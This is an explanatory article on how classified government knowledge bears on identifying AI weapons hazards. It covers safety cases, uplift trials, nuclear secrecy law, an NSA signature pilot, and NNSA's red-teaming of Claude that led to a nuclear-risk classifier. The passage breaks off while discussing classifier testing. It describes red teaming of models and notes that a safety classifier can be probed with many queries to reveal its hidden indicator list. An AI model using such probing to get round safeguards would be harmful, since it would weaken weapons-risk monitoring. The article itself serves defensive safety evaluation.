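# Classified threat knowledge in the identification of AI hazards

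## What is classified threat knowledge, and where does hazard identification need it?

Classified threat knowledge is information about weapons, attackers and methods of attack that a government restricts by law to people it has vetted. It matters to AI because developers now test their most capable models for the ability to help someone build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, or carry out a major cyberattack. Some of these tests need only public science, but others depend on facts that governments keep secret, such as the stage at which weapons programmes usually fail, or who is attempting one now. The specialists who know these facts mostly work for governments, and they are not allowed to share them with most of the engineers who build the models.

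### The terms of a hazard analysis

Hazard identification is the step of a risk analysis that lists the ways a system could lead to harm, before anyone estimates how likely or severe they are. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, uses a wider definition from the international standard ISO 31010, under which the analyst must also understand where each risk comes from and through what scenario it would lead to harm. When the harm is deliberate, analysts describe that scenario in a threat model, which covers who might cause harm, with what resources, how, and why.

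Uplift is the help a model gives an attacker in such a scenario beyond what other available means would provide. Researchers can measure it by comparing people who have a model with people who do not. In a March 2026 trial that Zhang describes, novices with access to several leading language models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices with only internet search. Developers also rely on red teaming, in which experts act as adversaries to find out what harmful help a model gives. Either method can mislead if its questions omit the steps that hold attackers back, and writing questions that cover those steps requires knowledge of attackers.

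Some developers set out their reasoning as a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the company's new processes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual lines of argument. A developer can argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. The argument from inability depends most on hazard identification, because a developer must know which abilities are dangerous to show that a model lacks them.

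Any safety case relies on a completeness claim, the claim that hazard identification has missed no important hazard. Developers often leave this claim unstated. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, included "Threat modeling is sufficient" among the numbered claims in its *Risk Report* (2026), in the chapter on misalignment, meaning models that act on aims their developers did not intend. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers, and most scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The median score for risk identification as a whole was 16%. These scores measure companies' written commitments, which may differ from what the companies do.

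### Three kinds of closed information

Classified information is information a government restricts by law to people with a clearance and a need to know. US officials assign it to one of three levels, Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, according to the damage they expect from its disclosure. A clearance is the government's authorisation, after a background investigation, to see material up to a given level. A need to know means that the person's work requires that particular information. People read and discuss classified information in a secure facility, a government-approved room where phones are left outside and secret material is kept on computers with no connection to the public internet. An AI test question that contains a secret therefore cannot be sent to a company's ordinary servers. A US statute restricts information on the design and production of nuclear weapons under a separate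 category, Restricted Data, regardless of who produces it.

A cleared expert is a specialist whom a government has authorised to see classified information in their field. An uncleared reviewer is anyone who must judge a conclusion without access to the classified part of its evidence. This usually includes journalists, academics, most legislators' staff and most of a developer's employees.

Other information is unclassified but too dangerous to publish. A biologist who combines several published papers may see a route to harm that none of them describes. She, her journal or her employer may withhold the work even if no secrecy law applies to her. AI developers also withhold test questions and results. Zhang observes that this may reduce the danger from the information but makes it harder for others to verify the quality of the tests.

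Companies also keep trade secrets. Anthropic redacts its published Risk Reports to protect, among other things, its training methods and the organisations it works with, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

Trade secrets, dangerous but unclassified findings, and classified evidence differ in who can disclose them. A company can show its trade secrets to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement, and a legislature can oblige it to. Whoever holds dangerous but unclassified findings can share them with any colleague they trust. Only the government can release classified evidence, so a developer that wants to be transparent may have nothing it is allowed to show. Readers of a redacted report can't tell the three apart, because a black bar may hide a weapons secret or the name of a contractor.

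Some classified material can be shared through sanitised statements and classified annexes. A sanitised statement is a version of a classified finding from which officials have removed the secret content. A classified annex is the part of a report or safety case that contains the secret evidence, and only cleared readers can see it.

### Where secret knowledge enters

Hazard identification first needs classified threat knowledge when a company decides which hazards to list. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, a capability qualifies for close tracking only if it meets five criteria. Two of them are that someone can identify a causal pathway to severe harm and that someone can build tests that closely track the capability. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions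 of dollars in economic damage. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement qualify. OpenAI places nuclear and radiological weapons in a lower tier, "Research Categories", and plans to heighten safeguards for them in consultation with the US government, "accounting for the complexity of classified information handling". A company without cleared staff would struggle to meet either criterion in the nuclear field, because part of the pathway and some of the useful test questions are secret. In December 2024, OpenAI reported in the system card released with its o1 model that it had used no classified information or Restricted Data, which limited its ability to assess certain steps of weapons development. It believed that o1 could not meaningfully help with such development, but said a comprehensive evaluation would require the Department of Energy.

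Hazard identification also needs classified knowledge about threat actors and the routes they might take. Zhang collected every description of a threat actor in the policies of twelve developers as of April 2026, and the descriptions varied widely. The start-up Magic described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Google DeepMind wrote of "low to medium resourced actors". Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no actor in either the weapons or the cyber field. The policies consistently gave less attention to nuclear actors than to biological and chemical ones. The public record is a poor guide to threat actors because it has the most detail on attackers who got caught. Intelligence services may know of others and how far they got.

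Anthropic's own description of the threat actors has changed. In its version history, Anthropic (2026) records that in March 2025 it added a threshold for help to "moderately resourced state programs". By April 2026, in the wording Zhang quotes, the actors were "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and the policy in force from July 2026 refers to a well-resourced team. Anthropic said that a revision in May was meant to track the threat of concern better. A reader without a security clearance can see that the description changed, but will find it much harder to judge whether it is now closer to the people governments worry about.

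A developer then has to decide how much help is too much. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it gives novices with a basic technical background meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021 did. It reaches the Critical threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or if it can carry a biological threat through the full engineering cycle without human intervention. Anthropic also separates known weapons from new ones. Its threshold for known weapons concerns significant help to people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. Its threshold for new weapons concerns a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. A model crosses it if it could replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists whom the team would have to recruit if it had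 only the best AI models of 2023. The resulting harm must also have the potential to match or exceed that of COVID-19.

All of this wording is public, but applying it requires facts that may not be public. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is based on the assumption that scarce expertise is "currently the primary barrier" to making them. Cleared experts may be able to confirm that, or may know that something else stops most programmes. Uplift is the difference between what an attacker can do with a model's help and without it, so a team that misjudges what the attacker can already do will misjudge uplift by the same amount.

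OpenAI's cyber thresholds raise the same problem. A model is High if it automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. It is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention, or can devise and execute new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI first designated a model Critical in *Path to Astra*, a September 2026 post. By late October it had released another model at that level to ChatGPT subscribers and developers, with the protections built for Astra, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). The definitions may change, since Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses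 Frontier RL Training* reported in August that OpenAI is rewriting the framework. Any successor will still need some notion of a hardened target, and the people who know best how well a military network or a power grid withstands attack are often those who defend it, or attack its foreign counterparts, under secrecy rules.

Testers base their questions on what they know. For example, PhD-level virologists wrote the 322 questions of one virology test from their own laboratory experience. In nuclear matters, a question can itself be secret, because asking about a particular step reveals that the step matters. This is one reason the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, is better placed than a company to test a model against nuclear secrets.

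Graders need an answer key to score answers, and a key compiled from open literature has the same gaps and mistakes as that literature. A grader using it will give full marks to a fluent answer that repeats a published error.

Last, someone has to review the alarming outputs and decide which to dismiss. Language models produce confident nonsense, so a sensible analyst without a security clearance will discount an answer that contradicts the published literature. If a model ever produced a true answer that governments had kept out of that literature, the analyst would dismiss it too.

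### An invented entry in a hazard log

Safety engineers record hazards in a hazard log, a running table of each hazard with its causes, evidence and status. Suppose there were a material called hushglass, and a single pane of it could silence every radio within a mile. A government made hushglass decades ago and classified the work. A developer now wants to know whether its model could help someone make more.

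| Point in the analysis | Entry by the uncleared team | Correction by the cleared team |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards listed | The model helps someone make hushglass. | Add a hazard: the model helps someone repair old panes, some of which went missing. |
| Actors and routes | Lone hobbyists follow the one published recipe: melt, pour, cool. | Hobbyists give up at the furnace. A rich club of pranksters already makes panes, but they crack as they cool. |
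| Danger threshold | The model guides a beginner through all three stages. | The model can explain why a pane cracked. |
| Test questions | Forty questions, thirty of them on melting. | Thirty on cooling, ten on repair. |
| Scoring | An answer is right if it gives the published cooling time of two days. | The published time is wrong, and panes cooled for two days always crack. |
| Alarming outputs | Dismiss advice to cool the pane in sand, which no paper supports. Escalate a long recipe for a double-strength pane. | Sand works, so escalate the advice. Nobody has ever made a double-strength pane work, so close the other case. |

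The uncleared team did nothing careless when it read the literature and tested what the literature treats as difficult. But if the model is poor at melting, the team will miss a hazard, because it will report that the model falls short of the threshold while the pranksters get the one piece of advice they lacked. The double-strength recipe is a false alarm, which also does harm, perhaps by delaying a release or leading to a filter that refuses ordinary questions from glassmakers. False alarms tend to come to light because the people they affect complain, whereas a missed hazard can go unnoticed until someone uses it.

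The right-hand column is also incomplete. Cleared experts know what their own government tried and what its intelligence services noticed, but a model might find a route that neither covers. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That limit also applies to tests run by people with clearances.

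The cleared team also cannot hand its column back, because any reader could see from the shift from melting to cooling where the difficulty lies, even if every question stayed secret. So the corrections go into a classified annex, and the public might get a sanitised statement that government experts reviewed the entry and recommended changes to the tests. An outsider cannot tell from that statement whether the experts changed one row or six.

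### Why a closed completeness claim is hard to believe

A claim that a hazard list is complete persuades only people who can examine the grounds for it. Ordinarily a sceptic tests the claim by naming a hazard that seems to be missing, and the analysts either point to the entry or add one. This test does not work when part of the list is secret. If the sceptic asks about sand, for example, the cleared team cannot say that it has covered sand, because that would confirm that sand matters. Nor can it safely say that sand is irrelevant, because if it routinely ruled out harmless suggestions, the ones it declined to rule out would soon reveal what is on the secret list. The sceptic learns nothing, and the analysts lose much of the benefit of her criticism.

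The problem grows as models improve. When models were plainly too weak to help anyone, a developer could point to their general incompetence, and the exact list of hazards mattered less. That argument is getting weaker. In February 2026, by Zhang's account, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction, and warned that clearly ruling out its next threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible". Once a model can do some of the relevant work, the assessment depends on knowing which tasks matter, and cleared experts hold some of that knowledge. An uncleared reviewer can then examine little beyond the procedure, such as who looked for hazards, what they had access to, and whether anyone was free to object.

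## Why do cleared government experts hold this knowledge, and how much does it add to open sources?

Governments keep knowledge about weapons and attackers secret for different reasons in different fields. US law makes most knowledge of nuclear weapons design secret, even when a private citizen works it out independently. Intelligence agencies hide the software flaws they exploit, because a flaw is no longer useful to them once the developer fixes it. Biologists and chemists publish most of their research, and governments mainly keep secret their records of old weapons programmes and their intelligence about new ones.

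There is little evidence on how much this knowledge adds to open sources. The most useful tests are a 1960s experiment at a US weapons laboratory, an evaluation of a scheme that gave companies secret data about hackers, and a 2025 trial in which novices tried to do laboratory biology with and without AI models.

### Nuclear weapons: secret from the start

Congress created the category of Restricted Data in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which moved control of atomic energy from the Army to a civilian commission. Congress kept the category in the Act of 1954, which is still in force. The Department of Energy's online reference page *Restricted Data* defines it as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy. Data leave the category only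 when officials declassify or remove them.

Unlike most other secrets, nuclear secrets are classified by default and stay classified until an official decides to release them. Many lawyers therefore read the Act to mean that nuclear weapons information is "born secret", or classified from the moment anyone, anywhere, creates it. On this reading, a physicist working alone could write a document that she has no right to show anyone. The doctrine could even make it a crime to discuss information that is already public. The Department of Energy has called it controversial.

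The Act gives the department authority over Restricted Data throughout the government, as the department explained in the Federal Register (2018) when it revised its rules. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the head of the department's Office of Classification determines whether nuclear-related information is Restricted Data. The same official decides whether new information in a subject the department has already declassified should be secret, unless that information has spread widely in the open literature.

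The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) allowed only the secretary of energy or the deputy secretary to classify ideas that private people developed outside government contracts. The official had to do so personally and in writing, and the department then had to publish a notice. That procedure suits a lone inventor, but a language model can produce hundreds of new passages on nuclear questions in an afternoon, and no cabinet member could rule on each one.

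The born-secret doctrine has reached the courts once. In 1979 the journalist Howard Morland wrote an article for the magazine *The Progressive* in which he claimed to reveal the secret of the hydrogen bomb. He had compiled it from publicly available sources, but the Department of Energy said it was still Restricted Data, and the government sued to stop publication. In March, Judge Robert Warren granted a temporary injunction in *United States v. Progressive*. While the magazine was appealing, other people published similar material, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* printed the article in November, and no higher court ever ruled on whether the doctrine is constitutional.

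The case is only partial evidence that a determined amateur can find the most closely guarded secrets in a library, though it is often cited as proof. Morland got close enough to alarm the government, but readers without clearances could not tell how much of his account was right, and he later corrected part of it. The best public clue to the account's accuracy was the lawsuit, since the government was unlikely to have sued over an account with no truth in it.

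US rules now require cleared people to avoid giving such clues. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, anyone with access to Restricted Data must not confirm or expand upon the classification status or technical accuracy of material in the open literature that is, or might be, Restricted Data. The stated reason is that a comment can do more damage than the original publication by confirming where the secret is and that it is correct.

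Classification makes it hard for an AI developer to evaluate what its model says about weapons. A detailed answer to a question about weapons design might be public physics, a real secret or nonsense. A physicist at the company can compare it with the literature, but that settles only the easy cases. A former classmate at a weapons laboratory isn't allowed to tell her whether the answer is right or whether it is secret. If it is secret, the company now has Restricted Data on an ordinary server without knowing it. Deleting every suspicious output would destroy the evidence that the test was meant to gather. OpenAI described this problem in 2024 when it said that it could not fully assess certain steps of nuclear weapons development.

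### Cyber operations: secrets that expire

Agencies such as the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Britain's GCHQ collect electronic intelligence and help defend their countries' networks. They keep some of the software flaws they discover secret so that they can use them against foreign targets. Both governments have a formal process in which officials weigh that benefit against the benefit of telling the manufacturer. No statute automatically makes a software flaw secret, so anyone else can find the same flaw without breaking secrecy law. An AI developer's model, for example, may discover flaws whose details the state then wants to restrict.

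These secrets do not last long. A flaw stops mattering once the manufacturer fixes it and customers install the fix. Tools also leak. In April 2017 a group that called itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that researchers widely attribute to NSA. A month later, other attackers used one of them to spread the WannaCry ransomware worldwide. An analyst without a clearance who listed the available attack tools in March 2017 would have missed an important one, but could have added it from news reports by May.

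Knowledge of adversaries lasts longer. It includes which groups are attacking, whom they work for, what they want and how they usually get in. General Keith Alexander, who led both NSA and the US military's Cyber Command, explained the state's advantage here at a hearing recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *Budget Request for Information Technology and Cyber Operations Programs* (2012). He said the Defense Department had defensive and offensive capabilities and, together with the intelligence agencies, could see globally. A company usually sees only its own network. But when the chairman asked what single change in the law would help most, Alexander chose information sharing, because his command could stop only the attacks it could see. Companies run much of the infrastructure that attackers want to reach, so they know about some attacks before the government does.

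Access to secrets also doesn't guarantee a realistic test. *Cyber Assessments* (2019), from the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), drew on nearly 40 assessments with military commands and services and more than 60 other test events. It reported that the skill gap between the Defense Department's own red teams and the state attackers they were meant to imitate was widening. It also warned about assessments that do not portray the full threat.

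### Biology and chemistry: open science, closed files

Biologists publish their methods so that others can repeat them, and no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act automatically makes their discoveries secret. This is why virologists could write the 322-question virology test from their own laboratory experience. Governments classify mostly the history of earlier weapons programmes, including what they tried, what worked and where they got stuck, and intelligence about who is trying to develop weapons now.

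Classified files sometimes cover an entire weapons programme that open sources barely mention. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme. In 1988, the open literature contained little more than suspicions about this programme. Western governments learned much about its size the following year from Vladimir Pasechnik, a Soviet scientist who defected to Britain.

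In other cases outsiders have learned a great deal. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had also tried and failed to make biological weapons. Researchers later interviewed members in prison and published an account of what had gone wrong, which was possible only because the police had caught the sect.

Chemistry is similar, although states that have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare their stockpiles and production plants to an international inspectorate. The inspectorate keeps many of the details confidential, so it holds some of the field's closed knowledge alongside national governments.

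### Skill that nobody wrote down

Secrecy laws cover information, but some of what weapons scientists know has never been put into words, equations or diagrams. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) calls this tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of it as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Knowing how to ride a bicycle is an example, since reading a book about bicycles is a poor substitute for it.

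MacKenzie and Spinardi, of the University of Edinburgh, studied the historical record of how nuclear weapons developed and spread, along with the recollections of people who had designed them. Both sources suggested that tacit knowledge is crucial. The researchers concluded that if the designers stopped work and retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented", even if every document survived. A later generation would have to reinvent much of the work rather than copy it.

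They gave an example in a summary for The Independent. The leading physicists of the wartime Manhattan Project thought at first that producing the plutonium or enriched uranium would be the hard part and that turning it into a bomb would be simple. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because the job there would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

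An AI developer's uncleared team is likely to make the same kind of mistake, because it too knows the science but has never done the work. A cleared expert contributes partly through access to an archive and partly through memory of things going wrong, so giving the company the archive would supply only some of what the expert offers.

MacKenzie and Spinardi relied partly on what designers remembered, and designers have an interest in believing that nobody could replace them, which is a reason for caution about the study. Their definition of tacit knowledge also covers both what people cannot put into words and what they simply have not. A chatbot cannot pass on the first kind, but the second may become available to it once somebody films the technique or answers a question about it on a forum. A model trained on many such fragments might be able to tell a struggling beginner what to change,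 which is much of what an experienced colleague does.

How far written material can substitute for tacit knowledge matters a great deal for AI hazards. If most tacit knowledge can't be put into words, an attacker would still need years of practice, even with help from a model that has read everything. If most of it just hasn't been written down, models and open literature could gradually remove the barrier without anyone leaking a secret. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, Dennis asks how essential such knowledge is to the spread of these weapons. The answer may well differ between steps of a weapons programme.

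### Three physicists and a library

In May 1964 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, began to test how much protection secrecy gave. It paid three physicists who had just received their PhDs and had no weapons experience to try to design a working nuclear weapon. They could use only unclassified information, with basic computing and technical support. The laboratory called this the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country to acquire the bomb. The physicists' goal was an explosive powerful enough that a small nation with a few such weapons would have more influence abroad.

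The work took three person-years over about two and a half years and ended in April 1967. The government has released only a heavily redacted version of the summary. According to that version, the laboratory's weapons experts apparently judged the design credible.

In the 1960s, three capable physicists could produce a plausible nuclear weapon design on paper from the open literature in a few years. This is strong evidence against the idea that secrecy protected the basic design. The open literature has grown a great deal since then, and a language model can search and explain it faster than they could.

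The experiment is much weaker evidence about whether a small country could have built a weapon. The team did not have to obtain nuclear material, run a factory or test a device. Dennis's list of what a country needs, which he calls incomplete, includes processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, and institutions that can manage a large construction project, as well as physicists. The Livermore team tested the part of the job that Wigner had thought too easy. The experiment also used only one team, and the laboratory chose its members.

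The grading is the part of the experiment most relevant to AI. The three physicists could produce a design, but only the laboratory's experts could tell whether it was any good, because they knew what had worked in real weapons. If the physicists had done the same work at a private company, they would have had no one to ask. An AI developer has the same problem when its model writes something similar.

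### Two detections out of fifty-two

In cyber defence, evaluators tried to count what classified knowledge added. In May 2011 the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security launched a pilot programme that used secret NSA data to protect defence contractors. The data were signatures, patterns that identify known malicious software or suspicious behaviour on a network. William Lynn, the deputy defence secretary, was enthusiastic, and Infosecurity Magazine quoted him as saying that some people called the government's signatures, gathered from intelligence work, a "special sauce".

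The arrangement let companies benefit from the secrets without revealing them to all their staff. According to EPIC, a privacy group that later sued for records of the programme, NSA worked with the internet providers AT&T, Verizon and CenturyLink, which applied the signatures to traffic on its way to the contractors. The providers quarantined malicious emails and redirected traffic bound for harmful sites. NSA said it would not filter the traffic directly or receive the malicious code the providers caught.

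Carnegie Mellon University evaluated the pilot for the Pentagon. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade news site citing a *Washington Post* report, the evaluation's main result was that only two of the pilot's 52 detections of malicious activity (about 4%) came from NSA threat data that the companies did not already have. Treating the 52 cases as a random sample of attacks gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 13%, which is wide because there are so few cases.

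This seems at odds with what officials had claimed. Midway through the pilot, Lynn said that it had already shown the department "hundreds of signatures we wouldn't previously have seen" and had stopped hundreds of attempted intrusions, Miles reported for the military's press service in *Sharing intelligence helps contractors strengthen cyber defenses*. The claims may not conflict, because a signature is not a detection, and Lynn may have counted different events over a different period. His remark could even mean that the department was learning from the companies. Still, anyone who had heard only about the special sauce would have expected more than two detections.

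In Reuters' *Decision on expanding cyber defense program due in March* (2012), the Pentagon's cyber policy chief, Eric Rosenbach, said the pilot had shown it could provide some additional protection, though he didn't claim it was "perfect" or "bulletproof". The government continued the programme and prepared to expand it.

The figure of two in 52 could understate or overstate the value of classified knowledge. It counts all attacks equally, though the two extra detections may have been the two most dangerous. It also leaves out any attack that neither set of signatures detected. The 17 companies in the pilot included the largest US weapons makers, which probably had better defences than most firms. The Carnegie Mellon study suggested that companies with weaker defences could benefit more, though good commercial signatures, which are not secret, might also have helped them. Signatures are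 also only one sort of classified knowledge, and a pattern that identifies last year's malware reveals little about a foreign agency's plans.

In March 2012 Congressman Michael Conaway asked General Alexander how anyone knew that the secret data was new to industry, and that the government had not simply classified things companies already knew. Alexander replied that it would be easier to answer in a classified setting. He added that the government could tell from a company's defences whether it had a given signature, and that successful attacks later showed which companies had lacked one. This is a reasonable way to measure the gap between what the government knew and what industry knew, but it means that the government, which held the secrets, was also best placed to judge how useful they were.

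### A trial with novices in a real laboratory

In biology, researchers can measure some of the danger without classified information. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to work through tasks that together modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They randomly assigned the participants to two groups: 77 had access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 had the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers.

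Hong and colleagues tried to prevent participants from getting help from other people. They gave participants a goal for each task but no instructions. Participants had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included items they did not need. Beyond safety training, nobody taught them to use the equipment, and the researchers blocked email and messaging. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

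The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model group did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider and statistically significant.

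When the researchers pooled the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that models made success less likely. People with models also got further before they failed. Hong and colleagues split the tasks into 22 steps, and on 21 of them a larger share of people with models than without got through.

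The main result leaves open the possibility that the models helped. Success rates were so far below expectations that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, while outside experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%.

The trial provides some evidence about tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because a video can show how healthy cells look or how to keep a sample sterile. Growing cells depends on skills that people traditionally learn from a mentor, but it was easier than the researchers had expected, and more than half of the novices who had only the internet succeeded. Assembling DNA was far harder than expected. The models often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials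 for it, and the novices could not always spot the mistakes. So open sources had already replaced part of what a mentor teaches, while the models failed at a task that seems suited to them.

A developer who relied only on the March 2026 trial of written biosecurity questions would expect far more uplift than Hong and colleagues found in the laboratory. Correcting that expectation required an ordinary laboratory and careful blinding. National security experts on the advisory board of their laboratory trial helped assess the risks of publishing, but Hong and colleagues describe no use of classified evidence.

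The trial provides little evidence about well-resourced attackers. Its participants were mostly undergraduates, and they did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against using their estimate as a worst case. The models they tested date from mid-2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since. The trial also could not show whether its tasks are the ones that have stopped real weapons programmes. The researchers chose the tasks from open science, and someone who had read the classified files might have chosen others.

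### What the secrets are good for

The three fields differ both in why the knowledge is secret and in where it seems to help most.

| Field | What keeps the knowledge secret | What outsiders have managed | Where cleared experts are hardest to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | A statute, from the moment of creation | A credible design on paper, in the Livermore experiment | Judging whether an output is correct or secret; engineering experience |
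| Cyber | Agencies' decisions to keep flaws, tools and intelligence to themselves | 50 of the 52 detections in the signature pilot | Unrepaired flaws; the methods and aims of state attackers |
| Biology and chemistry | Classification of old programmes and current intelligence | A direct measurement of uplift for novices, by Hong and colleagues | Who is trying; where past programmes failed |

One view is that people with secret knowledge can identify hazards that nobody else can. The best example is the Soviet biological weapons programme, which outsiders could suspect but could not describe. On this view, the low count in the signature pilot hardly matters, because a single omission can make hazard identification fail. A source that adds two items in 52 is worth having if one of them is the attack that shuts down a power grid. The weakness of this view is that its supporters usually cannot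 produce their examples, because those who have the evidence are under orders not to share it. Those people also have professional reasons to think highly of the evidence.

A more modest view is that outsiders can write most of the list themselves, and need cleared experts mainly to correct danger thresholds and discard false alarms. This fits the Livermore experiment, in which three outsiders produced the design and insiders judged it credible. In the signature pilot, too, companies already had the data behind nearly all the detections. The view is also practical, because cleared experts are scarce and a developer will get more from them by asking them to check 20 doubtful outputs than by asking them to think of everything that could go wrong.

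But an expert who only corrects thresholds may still find the most important hazard. In the hushglass example, the uncleared team already had the right hazard on its list, and moving its threshold from beginners to the practised pranksters would have revealed the real danger.

How much classified knowledge adds probably depends on the kind of attacker a developer is considering. For novices, trials like the one by Hong and colleagues measure the danger directly, so a clearance adds little. Researchers cannot recruit a random sample of state programmes or teams with millions of dollars, and intelligence agencies hold most of the evidence about them. None of the three tests covers these attackers well. Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons now applies to such well-funded teams, so as models improve, the judgement that matters increasingly concerns attackers about whom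 open evidence is weakest.

A fairer test of the two views would be to give the same model to an uncleared team and a cleared team, have each write a hazard analysis, and compare the two. A cleared referee could count the hazards that only the cleared team listed, the thresholds it set differently, and the alarms it dismissed. The entries would stay secret, but officials might be able to release the three totals.

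## How did NNSA test a company's model against nuclear secrets?

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began testing Anthropic's Claude models in April 2024. For about a year, its staff questioned the models in a secure environment. NNSA then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that the company could use without learning the secrets behind them. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts text into categories. In August 2025, the company announced that it was already using the classifier to check conversations with Claude for signs of nuclear weapons development.

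NNSA and Anthropic never shared their most sensitive material with each other, namely NNSA's classified information and Anthropic's user conversations. Keeping this material separate made the project possible, but it also explains many of the gaps in the evidence.

### Taking the model to the secrets

NNSA could not send classified questions to Anthropic's ordinary servers, so it had to test the model in a classified environment. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, published in November 2024, NNSA had been red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet since April. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, in a top secret environment. It used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, a cloud computing company, to prepare Claude for government use.

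A closed network suits this kind of test because ordinary use does not change a language model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its answers. A tester can therefore ask a copy of Claude about a secret without passing the secret to the company, as long as nobody takes the transcripts out or trains another model on them. If an answer contains Restricted Data, it is already on a suitable computer, and the person reading it can recognise it.

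At this stage, NNSA held the classified information and questioned the model. Anthropic supplied the model and learned only what the agency could tell it about the results. The company did not publish the findings, but it told Axios it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests.

The pilot was due to run until February 2025 and to cover a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had released that model in June 2024, so any tests NNSA ran on it that winter came too late to affect the release decision. They could still help the company improve its safeguards or prepare for the next model.

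The harder the testers tried, the more reassuring a clean result would be. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor the Axios report specifies how many testers there were, how many hours they spent, or whether NNSA had a version of Claude without its safety training. Without such a version, testers might see only refusals, which would not show how much information the model contains. Anthropic also tests versions with the safeguards removed in its own evaluations, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6.

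### A list the company could see

After the year of red teaming, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of nuclear risk indicators meant to separate conversations that might concern weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic says NNSA developed the list at a classification level that allowed the company's team to see it. The list is not necessarily public, and the company's announcement gives no examples from it.

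The list works like a sanitised statement that a company can act on. Writing one is difficult because the more precisely it describes the danger, the more it reveals. In the hushglass example, a list that named only cooling would reveal which step is hard. Officials could hide this by listing melting, pouring and cooling together, but the company would then flag many more innocent glassmakers. Outsiders cannot tell how NNSA balanced precision against secrecy.

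Anthropic's Policy and Safeguards teams used the list to build the classifier, which the company compares to a spam filter. Anthropic now held Claude, the classifier and the list, while NNSA kept the classified reasons for including each indicator.

A classifier of this kind can also leak information, because someone who could submit thousands of questions and see which ones it flagged could work out roughly what the list contains. The risk is smaller if only the company's staff see the flags, which is an advantage of monitoring conversations over visibly blocking them. The risk grows with each additional company that runs a copy.

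### More than 300 invented prompts

Anthropic then had to test the classifier. The most realistic test would have been to let NNSA's experts label a sample of real conversations, but that would have shown users' private chats to a weapons agency. NNSA's classified questions would also have made a good test, but Anthropic could not have looked at the ones its classifier got wrong.

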